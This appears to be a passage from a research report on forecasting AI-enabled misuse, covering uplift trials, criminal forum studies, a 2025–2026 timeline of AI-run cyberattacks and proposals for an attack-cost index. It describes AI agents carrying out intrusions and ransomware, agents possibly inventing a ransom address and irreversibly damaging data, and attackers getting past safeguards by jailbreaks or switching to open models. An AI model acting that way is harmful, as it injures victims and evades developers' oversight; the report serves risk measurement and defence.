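### When almost nobody succeeds

The Active Site trial also shows that a ratio means little when successes are rare. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions, or 148 hours. If the two groups attended equally, people with AI worked about 11,400 hours for four successes, and people without it worked about 11,200 hours for five. The table compares the actual result with three hypothetical ones in which only one to four people had a different outcome.

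| Successes with AI (of 77) | Successes without AI (of 76) | Ratio of success rates | Hours per success with AI | Hours per success without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (actual) | 5 (actual) | 0.79 | 2,850 | 2,250 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.99 | 2,280 | 2,250 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.23 | 2,280 | 2,810 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.97 | 1,900 | 3,750 |

Taken literally, the result means that AI raised the skill required by more than a quarter. If two more people had succeeded with AI and two fewer without it, AI would have halved the skill required. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI preventing three quarters of successes or more than doubling them.

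Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer did. They calculate that, at the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed roughly 250 people in each group, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory.

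When nobody succeeds, there is no ratio to calculate. Suppose 40 novices each spend eight hours on one of RAND's harder attacks without AI, and all fail. Their true success rate might be zero or as high as 7%, because at 7% there is still about a one in 20 chance that all 40 fail. At 7%, each success would take about 110 hours of work on average, while at zero no amount of time would be enough. If another 40 novices try with AI and also fail, the trial can't show whether the model is useless or almost good enough. Agents solved these same challenges only a few months later.

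Counting completed steps, as Che's team and Active Site did, partly solves this problem. If novices with AI reach step five and novices without it stop at step three, AI has helped even though both groups fail. But progress through the early steps predicts success only if the later ones aren't much harder. RAND's novices gained most on the early steps, which could mean that they were close to mastering the rest or that AI helped only with the easy part.

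### From uplift to timing

Even a precise uplift figure would leave out most of what a forecast needs. Of the four factors in the risk formula, a trial measures only how AI changes the chance of success, and only for people who have agreed to try. It can't show how many people would attempt misuse or how often, because researchers recruit the participants and set the number of attempts. Expert-based models try to estimate the other factors.

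Records from AI developers are a better source on who is trying to misuse AI. In a study of people who used its models for hacking, Anthropic rated 33% as medium or high risk in the first half of the study period and 56% in the second. The study covers real misusers, but only those Anthropic detected, and it doesn't measure what they could have done without AI.

Volunteers can behave differently from criminals. Active Site paid its participants by the hour and forbade them to study at home or ask anyone for help. A determined criminal could practise for a year or recruit a friend with the right training, so the trial may understate what such a person could achieve. It may also overstate it, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and no reason to fear the police.

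A trial also usually covers only some of the stages of a harmful act. Suppose an act has five stages, and a novice has a 50% chance of getting through each. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 70%, that rises to about 17%. A trial of any single stage would measure a 1.4-fold uplift, though the uplift for the whole act is more than fivefold.

If there is also a sixth stage that AI doesn't help with, where one novice in 1,000 succeeds, the uplift for the whole act is still more than fivefold, but the chance of success rises only from about three in 100,000 to about 17 in 100,000. Almost every attempt would still fail, though someone who knew only the ratio would expect a wave of attacks. Active Site left out two stages that could be like the sixth, obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory.

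Models also change faster than researchers can publish. Active Site held its last session on 22 August 2025, and the results came out six months later. RAND's hacking trial ended in January 2026, but the results came out on 28 May, after Claude Code had overtaken the tested models in April. RAND reported generally insignificant uplift. Less than three weeks later, on 17 June, Help Net Security covered the OALABS case, in which a novice had used agents to breach 14 companies. RAND's follow-up on agents came out on 25 June.

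RAND's trial tested chatbots and the intruder used agents, so the intrusion doesn't contradict the trial's results. But anyone who had treated the trial as a leading indicator of misuse would have been reassured at the wrong time. RAND's follow-up was much quicker because it needed no volunteers, but it still came after a real case.

Uplift can also rise without a new model, because people get better at using the ones they have. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture, although they needed to judge by eye whether cells were healthy. Using AI more didn't predict success in growing cells, so it isn't clear how much using it more skillfully would have helped. If skill does help, a trial of beginners underestimates how much the same model will help them after a year of use.

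Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, most of whom had worked on only one uplift study. The median study had 110 participants. The teams didn't expect to publish three of the studies, because of commercial secrecy or security. To see a trend, researchers would have to repeat the same trial with each new generation of models, using similar participants and giving them the same training in using AI.

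### What only a trial can show

Researchers still have reason to run trials because every other source of evidence leaves the cause of a rise in attacks in doubt. Attacks might rise because of AI, because of a new way to launder money or because more people are out of work. When researchers randomly assign who gets AI, the other explanations apply equally to both groups.

Trials can also reveal mistakes that tests of the model alone would miss. In Active Site's trial, 5.2% of participants with AI finished the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Anyone who knew only the models' test scores might also have expected novices with AI to do well in a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues cite a test of practical virology questions on which the best model beat 94% of expert virologists. The trial was too small to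 rule out that AI doubled the completion rate, but it showed that the tasks were much harder for novices than the forecasters thought, even with models that could answer most of the questions.

This kind of evidence still affects decisions about the newest models. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that this judgement rested mostly on evaluations in which experts and non-experts worked with the model.

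Uplift trials can help identify what still holds people back, but they can't predict when people will overcome it. If novices with AI plan well but fail at the lab work, they probably lack the hands-on skill. A tool that teaches that skill, or a robot that replaces it, then deserves more attention than another rise in test scores.

### When the agent does the whole task

Uplift studies are based on the assumption that a person does the task with AI's help. In several of the tests that Zhang, Knight and colleagues used, models working alone did better than novices working with them. Suppose novices score 10% without AI and 45% with it, while the model alone scores 60%. The trial would find a 4.5-fold uplift, but a novice who handed in the model's answers would score six times as high as one without AI. In such cases, the measured uplift understates what the model lets novices do.

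In hacking, the person may soon contribute little besides the intention. The OALABS intruder often gave only a vague instruction, and RAND's researchers did little more than restart frozen programs. A trial comparing novices with experts using the same agent might find hardly any difference between them. The minimum skill would be the ability to install the agent and keep it running, and most of the remaining cost would be tokens, which researchers can measure without recruiting participants.

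As long as people still have to handle the cells in a laboratory, a model's score alone doesn't cover the part of the work at which Active Site's participants failed, so researchers will have to keep testing people in laboratories to measure it.

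## Did attacks increase as costs fell?

If falling costs are an early sign of misuse, attacks since 2023 should have risen after costs fell. Costs did fall, but for more than two years no rise in attacks was visible. In May 2025 Malcolm Murray, later the lead author of the study that modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, asked in an essay on the website 3 Quarks Daily, "Where is all the AI-enabled cybercrime?" He adapted the question from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where all the aliens were if the universe had so many habitable planets.

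According to Murray, AI had been writing more convincing emails than people for four years and outscoring the average person on coding tasks for three. Cybersecurity experts he surveyed in 2024 had forecast large increases in cybercrime by the time he wrote. The losses people reported to the FBI were growing, but he saw no jump that AI might explain.

Lukosiute and colleagues doubted that anyone could detect even a 20% rise in worldwide damage, so loss totals might not have shown an increase even if there was one. But experts who forecast large increases presumably expected more than 20%.

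### Explanations for the missing attacks

Murray rated six possible explanations. He thought it very unlikely that criminals were saving their new abilities for one big strike, since that would take a lot of coordination among people who seldom cooperate. He gave little weight to developers' safeguards, because people kept getting around them and open-weight models had few. He also doubted that criminals were slow to adopt new technology, because ChatGPT had gained a million users in five days.

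Opening a chatbot account is much easier than reorganising a fraud business around AI, though. Murray partly acknowledges this when he compares criminals to factory owners, who took decades to redesign their work for electricity. He probably should have given slow adoption more weight.

He favoured three other explanations: AI made too many mistakes in messy real-world conditions, criminals' existing methods already paid very well, and AI could help with only the early steps of an attack. All three are about cost. Someone who spends as long correcting a model's code as they would have spent writing it has saved no time. A gang that already makes good money from ransomware will switch to a new method, however cheap, only if it beats the old one. And an attacker who gets phishing emails for almost nothing still has to pay for the rest of the break-in.

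The price of a single step was therefore a bad predictor of attacks. In the month of Murray's essay, an agent could turn a report on a known flaw into a working exploit for 25 cents, and no wave of attacks followed. The cost per successful break-in might have been a better predictor, because it includes failed attempts and the steps that AI couldn't do. The lack of a rise in attacks doesn't prove that this cost was still high, and nobody seems to have published the cost of a whole AI-run break-in at a real company in 2025, so there is no way to check.

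Murray didn't consider that some of the attacks might have gone unseen. Victims can report the use of AI only if they notice it.

### What criminals told each other

Misuse that victims can't recognise might still show up on forums where criminals discuss their tools. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts and found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that used words such as "GPT" or "Claude". They analysed about 3,200 of these threads closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

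They found plenty of interest in AI but little sign that it had changed cybercrime. People asked for free access to WormGPT and its rivals, speculated about the future of hacking and complained that AI-written code didn't work without an expert's help. Beginners had little use for that code because they could already get ready-made scripts that worked. Experienced programmers used AI much as legitimate programmers do, to look up errors and save some typing. The most common criminal or semi-criminal uses were mass-produced blogs that earn advertising money, fake followers and romance scams. Some of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

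Safeguards also seem to have made misuse somewhat harder. After 2024, forum users complained that it was hard to find a jailbreak that worked for more than a week. Some romance scammers also said they were losing victims because lonely people were turning to AI companions instead.

Hughes and colleagues advised industry and governments not to panic. They acknowledged that they couldn't see private groups or the larger gangs, but argued that if AI had transformed cybercrime, somebody would have started selling tools and guides on the open forums.

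That is a reasonable argument, but one of the team's own findings weakens it. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined steadily, which they take as a sign that the method worked and people no longer needed to talk about it. If so, a lack of discussion can't show that a tool has failed. But there had been no early burst of practical discussion about hacking agents, so the team was probably right about 2025.

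A second study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja et al., 2026), suggests that AI spread unevenly. It covers nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, from 2018 to January 2026. AI became a common topic where people shared general knowledge about hacking, stolen cards and fraud methods, but hardly came up where they discussed carrying out the fraud or laundering the proceeds. The community about defrauding banks first mentioned AI 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the one about money laundering first mentioned it after 27 months.

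Those delays partly reflect how quiet the communities were. The one about banks averaged 67 posts and comments a month, while the main fraud community averaged about 1,750. If one contribution in 1,000 had mentioned AI from the start, the first mention would have taken about 15 months to appear in the bank community and less than three weeks in the fraud community. The money-laundering community was busier than the bank community, and the same calculation gives about nine months, so its 27-month delay is better evidence that AI was slow to reach cash-out.

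Sundriyal and colleagues divided fraud into six stages. Of the 50,761 users in these communities, 72% posted about only one stage, and 9% posted about three or more. A trick that works for people who steal card numbers may therefore take a while to reach people who launder money.

### From writing tools to running attacks

Figures from security companies for the same period look much more alarming. CrowdStrike reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. But if the company counts every attack by a group that uses AI, the figure can rise even when the total number of attacks doesn't. For example, if ten groups each carry out 100 attacks a year and the number of groups using AI goes from three to six, attacks by AI-enabled groups double from 300 to 600 while the total stays at 1,000.

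In CSIS's view, AI was mainly making existing methods faster, cheaper and more accessible. The security company ReliaQuest found much the same, as Muncaster reported in *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest* (2026). In 2024 criminals mostly used AI to polish phishing emails and write basic scripts. By mid-2025 they could also buy deepfake services, and by June 2026 AI had become more central to their attacks, though the attacks hadn't fundamentally changed.

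AI developers can see part of this shift directly. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched what each user did to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 69% had Claude develop tools such as malicious software. Only 6.5% used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

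The team also scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model had contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The rise in medium-or-higher ratings, from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, is based on these scores. What users did changed less. Requests for help with developing tools fell by 12% and phishing by 9%, while searching a network for user accounts rose by 9% and automated data theft by 6%. The median user used 16 techniques in both halves.

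Behaviour therefore shifted from preparing attacks towards carrying them out, but probably by less than the ratings suggest. Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the study can't show how fast the total number of misusers was growing.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which Claude Code carried out most stages of the attacks by itself. The attackers compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They stood out because they had built software that let the model link one step to the next, though they used no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk users.

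Not every attacker could do this. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the files of a Chinese-speaking hacker who had told an agent running a DeepSeek model to find and attack targets. In a May 2026 session, the agent chose a type of software to attack, searched for systems that ran it and found one with a vulnerable version, but failed to get in. It then picked a more widely used product and found three vulnerable systems, but failed again. The same hacker took data from three organisations and gained control of 11 other systems through manual attacks.

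Unit 42 considers the failed attacks near misses because they would have worked on systems with weaker settings, and it notes that the agent did hundreds of hours of target research in minutes. But settings often stop attacks on real systems. No attempt in that session succeeded, so the cost per success was infinite, however little the attempts cost. The agent also made the hacker's home folder public on the internet, which is how the researchers found the operation.

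Other attackers were doing better by then. In June, OALABS reported that a novice had used agents to breach 14 companies. In July, Axios described a ransomware attack, known as JadePuffer, in which a lone hacker had AI agents do most of the work, including negotiating with the victim. The agents may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, in which case the victim couldn't have paid. They also irreversibly damaged the victim's data. Agents had made the break-in cheap, but they couldn't yet reliably collect the ransom.

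### The autumn of 2026

On 22 September there was still no sign of a general rise in attacks. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had issued security fixes at record rates over the summer, but nobody had observed a comparable increase in attacks. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that an unprecedented rise might come within months. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws to match the surge in flaws discovered.

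Three weeks later the agency announced that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) attributes them to "agentic offensive frameworks", ready-made programs that let a language model run an attack. Security testers built them to check their clients' defences. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the agency reported "a marked rise" in attacks, with effects ranging from outages to full compromise, but the agency gave no figures.

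The two November statements don't necessarily conflict. AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total hardly changes, if attackers are giving up other methods. An agency also needs time to collect reports and notice a pattern.

Cairn, which ran the NorForge campaign, was one of six frameworks the agency named. Artex attracted the most attention, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups had adopted it. CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents. In one attack, the agent found a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina within 90 minutes of receiving a very basic instruction.

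The clearest figures come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. The NorForge hacker's targets included Japanese shops, but the hacker breached only about 100 companies in four countries, too few to explain most of the increase.

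In a further warning on 5 December, the FBI said that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

The British agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and their agents' activity was conspicuous enough for defenders to spot easily. Attackers could now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. Florêncio and Herley's theory would predict this, since those who were safe only because attacking them was unprofitable should be the first new victims when attacks become cheaper.

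The absence of new techniques supports the agency's view, though that view is unsurprising from an agency whose job is to promote good practice. Still, many organisations had left these gaps open for years because closing them costs money and nothing had yet gone wrong.

### Costs and misuse side by side

The cost figures in this table are for different tasks, so the middle column is not a price series.

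| Date | Cost milestone | Observed misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Criminal chatbots sell for about $5 to $199 a month (Lin and colleagues) | Forum users show great interest but report little success (Hughes and colleagues) |
| 2024 | A tool researches a person and writes them a phishing email for about four cents (Heiding and colleagues) | Criminals use AI to polish phishing emails and write basic scripts (Muncaster) |
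| May 2025 | Agents exploit a reported flaw for 25 cents and find one for about $25 (Zhang and colleagues) | No visible jump in cybercrime (Murray) |
| October to December 2025 | A search of new smart contracts costs $1,738 per exploitable flaw (Xiao and colleagues) | Anthropic discloses an espionage campaign run largely by an agent (Guru and colleagues); forums show no major disruption (Hughes and colleagues) |
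| April to June 2026 | Agents solve all of RAND's hacking challenges for under $20 in total (RAND) | One hacker's autonomous attacks fail (Unit 42); a novice breaches 14 companies (Help Net Security) |
| July 2026 | An attack on the HAWK signature scheme costs about $100,000 (Anthropic) | Agents do most of the work in a ransomware attack (Axios) |
| September to October 2026 | Break-ins at online shops cost about $50 each in tokens (Claims Journal) | AI-assisted attacks rise markedly (Martin); breach reports surge in Japan (Nippon.com) |
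| November to December 2026 | Tokens for Anthropic's Mythos-class models cost 68% less than in April (Anthropic) | British and American agencies warn of AI-run campaigns (CyberScoop, Newsweek) |

Attacks increased after costs fell, as the indicator would predict. But costs had been falling throughout the period, so a rise at almost any date would have matched that prediction. A stricter test would need the cost of the same kind of break-in before and after September 2026, but only the later figure exists.

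### What caused the rise?

Lower costs, better agents, the spread of open-weight models and better detection are all possible causes of a rise in reported attacks, and counting incidents can't separate them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a count combines how much people use AI systems, how often each use does harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. For hacking, the number of reported AI break-ins is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the share of successes that somebody recognises as AI-run and reports.

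With invented numbers, here are three ways for monthly reports to rise from 100 to 400.

| Situation | Attempts | Share that succeed | Share recognised and reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 10,000 | 5% | 20% | 100 |
| Attempts become cheaper | 40,000 | 5% | 20% | 400 |
| Agents improve | 10,000 | 20% | 20% | 400 |
| Detection improves | 10,000 | 5% | 80% | 400 |

The number of recorded AI attacks depends heavily on detection, because an AI-run break-in by a careful attacker can look like any other. Investigators identify AI from traces such as instructions left in malicious software or an exposed server. The NorForge hacker, the novice with 14 victims and the hacker whom Unit 42 studied all became known through mistakes. Once the frameworks had names and recognisable patterns, security teams could label attacks that they would previously have recorded as ordinary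 break-ins.

But Japan's figures cover all unauthorised access, whether or not anyone suspected AI, so better detection of AI can't explain why reported breaches there rose eightfold in a few months. A single break-in at a supplier can lead many of its customers to report, which may have inflated the count. Companies may also have become more willing to report, but that probably wouldn't account for such a large and rapid rise.

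Some evidence points to better agent software. CyberScoop quotes Eric Loui of CrowdStrike as saying that many groups were using older models with safeguards that are easy to overcome. If older models were good enough, the software around them was probably what had changed. The hacker who failed in May and the one who succeeded in the autumn both used DeepSeek models with an agent framework, but the second used Cairn and also had Claude Code. They also attacked different targets, so the comparison is only suggestive.

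A better framework also lowers the attacker's cost, because it replaces skill and raises the success rate. The British agency said that the frameworks gave a typical attacker no new capability, only more speed and persistence at low cost. If cost is measured per success and includes skill, "better agents" and "lower cost" are largely the same explanation. Someone who tracked only token prices would treat them as competing explanations.

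The agency also mentioned cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. In the Unit 42 case, OpenAI's models refused some of the hacker's requests and the company disabled an account it linked to him, but his agent kept working with DeepSeek. As recently as July, however, an analyst had told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, so open models had either become popular quickly or were only part of the explanation.

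Defenders' use of AI may also have led to more attacks by giving attackers more known flaws to exploit. By November, large software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand in a month, partly because AI was finding them. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and anyone slow to install the fix remains exposed.

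Gradually falling costs can produce a sudden rise in attacks. Other gangs, like the scam gangs that use captive workers, have no reason to switch to AI until it becomes cheaper than their current method. If many gangs have similar costs, they will switch at about the same time. An abrupt increase in September could therefore result from years of falling costs, but it could equally result from the release of one good free tool.

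Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating use separately from harm, and not classifying a trend when plausible estimates span more than a factor of 100. Nobody has published a count of AI-run attempts, successful or not, so it may be right not to classify the trend in how dangerous each attempt had become. Cheap models and free frameworks together seem the most likely cause of the rise in attacks, but the evidence isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

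### How long was the lag?

The delay between a cheap demonstration and widespread use depends mostly on which demonstration you start from. If widespread use began in September 2026, that was 16 months after researchers showed that an agent could find and exploit a flaw for about $25, ten months after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, and five months after AISI reported that a model had taken over a whole practice network.

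The first of these is arguably too early, because the agents were attacking software that researchers had set up for them. The last may be too late, because criminals couldn't buy that model and didn't need it. A lag of about ten months is a fair middle guess, but anything from five to 16 months is defensible.

This estimate comes from a single episode of one kind of misuse. It also leaves out demonstrations that haven't led to widespread misuse, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. In 2024 Fang and colleagues showed that an agent could carry out a phone scam for less than $0.75, yet in 2025 scams that cloned relatives' voices accounted for only about $5 million of the losses in the FBI's report. If phone scams by AI agents take off in 2028, the lag will have been about four years. If they never take off, the demonstration will have been a false alarm with no lag to measure.

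Even a short lag could give more warning than incident reports do. The NCSC described the September rise in late November, so officials who relied on its announcement learned of the rise at least two months after it began. Someone who took AISI's April result as a warning would have had five months to prepare, but would also have had to disregard every earlier demonstration that did not seem to lead to attacks.

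Two models recently solved AISI's hardest hacking test, in which the testers had planted no flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Soon afterwards, on 1 December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their risk. If widespread criminal use of comparable abilities again follows the demonstration by five to 16 months, it will begin between May 2027 and April 2028. This assumes criminals can get a model as good as those two at a price they can afford.

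## How could a reliable cost indicator be built?

In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who feared that the cost of attacks would collapse, proposed tracking it with a basket of attacks, much as an inflation index tracks prices with a basket of goods. AI developers already tested which hacking tasks their models could do, but the team pointed out that a company can't tell from a high score which defences to buy.

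### DeepMind's basket of attacks

The team used records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of past break-ins, to choose seven types of attack for the basket. These were phishing, malicious software, denial of service (flooding a website with traffic until it fails), intercepting other people's communications, attacks on previously unknown flaws, and two common attacks on websites, SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Testers would identify the expensive stages of each attack, measure how well an AI model could do them, and combine the results into a "cost differential score". A higher score would mean the model could cut attackers' costs by more.

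Ten security experts at Google estimated the labour and money needed to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI, to find which stages were expensive. They valued labour at $500,000 a year and called any stage that took at least 10% of the total a "bottleneck", a looser use of the word than usual. Preparing the malicious software and other tools cost the most, averaging 36% of the total. If AI made this preparation free and changed nothing else, an average attack would still cost 64% as much as before.

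The dollar averages are less reliable than the percentages. A single case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, raised the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000. The averages are also based on a Google salary, which few criminals earn.

The team then tested one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 50 unpublished hacking challenges. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at tasks such as avoiding detection, but in only about 6% of attempts at exploiting flaws. From these results the team mapped which stages of an attack AI might make cheaper. The map has no dollar figures for attacks with AI, and it describes a model that is long out of date. Measuring a change in cost requires at least two sets of results, and DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a second.

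Others have taken up parts of the plan, but nobody seems to have priced a whole basket of attacks twice. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports results on the same two practice networks for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The consultancy Booz Allen started its *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) in September. The index tests models under identical conditions and keeps old results online, but it scores what models can do, not what they cost. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed the analysis of bottlenecks and a structured dataset of past attacks as open projects.

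### A small index

The calculation itself is easy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that attackers spend half of their money on phishing, 30% on website break-ins and 20% on bank fraud. AI then cuts the cost of phishing to 10% of its old level and the cost of website break-ins to 50%, while bank fraud costs the same as before. An arithmetic index multiplies each new cost by its weight and adds up the results:

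*0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.40*

A geometric index raises each new cost to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

*0.10^0.5 × 0.50^0.3 × 1.00^0.2 ≈ 0.26*

The arithmetic index gives the cost of repeating exactly the old mix of attacks, which has fallen from $100 to $40. The geometric index assumes that attackers switch towards whatever has become cheaper, while keeping each attack's share of their spending the same. For example, they still spend half of their money on phishing but get ten times as much of it.

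The gap between the two indices widens as costs fall further. If phishing becomes another ten times cheaper, the arithmetic index falls only from 0.40 to about 0.36, while the geometric index falls from 0.26 to 0.08. The arithmetic index cannot drop below 0.20 as long as bank fraud costs the same. That floor would be right if criminals had to do all three, but they can give up bank fraud and send more phishing emails.

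A sensible rule would be to add up the costs of each stage within an attack, because the attacker has to pay for all of them, and to use the geometric index across attacks that can replace one another. But the geometric index falls to zero as soon as any one attack becomes free, so it would have to exclude attacks like making a sexual deepfake, which now costs the user almost nothing.

### Choosing the weights

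Statisticians get their weights by asking households what they buy. There is no such survey of criminals, so whoever builds the index has to choose the weights, and that choice can affect the result more than the measurements do. If the weights in the example were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, perhaps because bank fraud does the most harm, the arithmetic index would be 0.76, a fall of 24% instead of 60%.

DeepMind chose its attacks partly by how common and severe they were, and partly by how likely AI was to help with them. The last criterion makes sense for finding dangers early, but it would bias an index. An inflation index of goods likely to get cheaper would nearly always show falling prices. The index should therefore include some attacks that AI probably won't help with much, and its publisher should release the cost of each attack so others can apply their own weights.

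Weights also go out of date because cheaper attacks change who gets attacked. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which spend little on security and have escaped attack mainly because skilled attackers were scarce. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. These firms are easier to break into, so an index that always uses a well-defended bank as its target would overstate what attackers pay.

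### When the target changes

When testers replace an old target with a new one, AI can seem to have become worse at hacking. Statisticians handle a similar problem by pricing the old and new versions of a product at the same time. In an invented example, testers attack a copy of an online shop and update the copy in 2027.

| Model tested | Cost per success, 2026 shop | Cost per success, 2027 shop |
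|---|---|---|
| Best model of 2026 | $50 | Not tested |
| Best model of 2027 | $20 | $80 |
| Best model of 2028 | Not tested | $40 |

The cost of attacking the 2026 shop fell to 40% of its old level, and the cost of attacking the 2027 shop then fell by half. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.5 gives 0.20, so progress in AI alone cut the cost by 80% in two years. But an attacker facing an up-to-date shop paid $50 in 2026 and $80 in 2027, because defences improved faster than AI did. An index should report both the linked series, which tracks progress in AI, and the up-to-date series, which is closer to what a criminal pays.

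### Attacks that used to be impossible

For the most worrying attacks, there may be no earlier cost to compare with this year's, because no model could carry them out last year. Testers can still record a lower limit on the cost, which is the amount they spent before giving up. The security company Irregular, which supplied DeepMind's 50 challenges when it was called Pattern Labs, recommends in *When Success Rates Mislead* that testers always report this amount, since a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one they abandoned after $2.

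Suppose a model fails a task 20 times at $100 a run. Its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, so a success costs at least about $720 on average, and the model may never succeed however much is spent. If a new model can do the task for $500, the cost has fallen by at least 30%, and possibly by much more, because the failures set no upper limit on the old cost.

When an attack has just become possible, the price of a human expert can sometimes serve as its starting price. But if no expert would or could do the job, it seems better to leave the attack out of the index for its first year and publish a separate list of such attacks. Otherwise a single made-up starting price could determine the whole result.

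### Turning cost into expected harm

Estimating damage from an index requires connecting it to a model of risk. SaferAI's nine models, which Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, are the most detailed attempt so far. Each covers one combination of attacker, target and method, such as a mid-level gang using ransomware against small companies.

The team first used incident data and case studies to estimate the yearly damage in a world without useful AI. It then chose two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of what AI could do. For the ransomware model, nine security experts estimated how the four factors in the risk formula, including the chance of success at each step, would change if AI could solve progressively harder tasks from these tests. They discussed their answers and then estimated again. For the other eight risk models, language models stood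 in for the experts. Finally, a computer drew random values from each expert's range of estimates thousands of times and multiplied them to get a spread of possible yearly losses.

AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine models, most in the one for simple phishing. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of the change, partly because the simulated experts predicted that attackers would run short of infrastructure or attract police attention. This counts against the view that cheaper attempts matter mainly because there will be more of them, though the finding rests only on estimates from language models.

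In the other two models, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to lower the risk. This seems to be partly an artefact of the simulated experts often giving narrower ranges than the ones they started from, which lowered the averages. For example, if an attack does $1 million of damage nine times in ten and $100 million the tenth time, the average is $10.9 million. An estimator who thinks AI changes nothing, but forgets the rare disaster, will put the average at $1 million. In the one model where the team could compare the two groups, human experts predicted a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

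The models also leave out any response by defenders, assume that attackers can get past safeguards, and can't account for attacks that never happened before AI, because multiplying a starting figure of zero still gives zero. The indicators are also becoming outdated. The best AI model solved 55% of Cybench when the team did its work. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94% of the tasks in a slightly smaller version, so the test can measure little further progress.

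Cost per success could be a better indicator than a test score. SaferAI's models treat an AI that solves a task for $10 the same as one that needs $10,000. Cost also remains informative after a test becomes too easy, since an AI that always succeeds can still get cheaper.

But researchers would also have to estimate how strongly attackers respond to cost. If a tenfold fall in cost could multiply the number of attempted attacks by anything from 1.6 to 32, researchers could measure the fall perfectly and still be uncertain by a factor of 20 about the number of attacks. Only repeated measurements of both cost and attacks can narrow that range.

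### A common threshold for AI companies

Risk models could also help decide when an AI company must add safeguards. Companies currently set their own thresholds, which are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking depends on the extra harm a model might cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anthropic had no threshold for hacking because it had dropped the category from its policy in February 2026, though it still restricted access to Mythos Preview.

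Anterola and colleagues, at Brown University and the French AI safety centre CeSIA, tried to express these thresholds in dollars of expected harm per year. They apply much the same formula as SaferAI, with and without AI, and add up the differences. They estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, sold to anyone who wants it, would add $67.9 billion of expected harm a year. They compare this with $1 billion, the amount of damage in California's legal definition of a catastrophic AI risk. To get below that, a company would have to cut attackers' access to about 1.5% of what open sale would give them.

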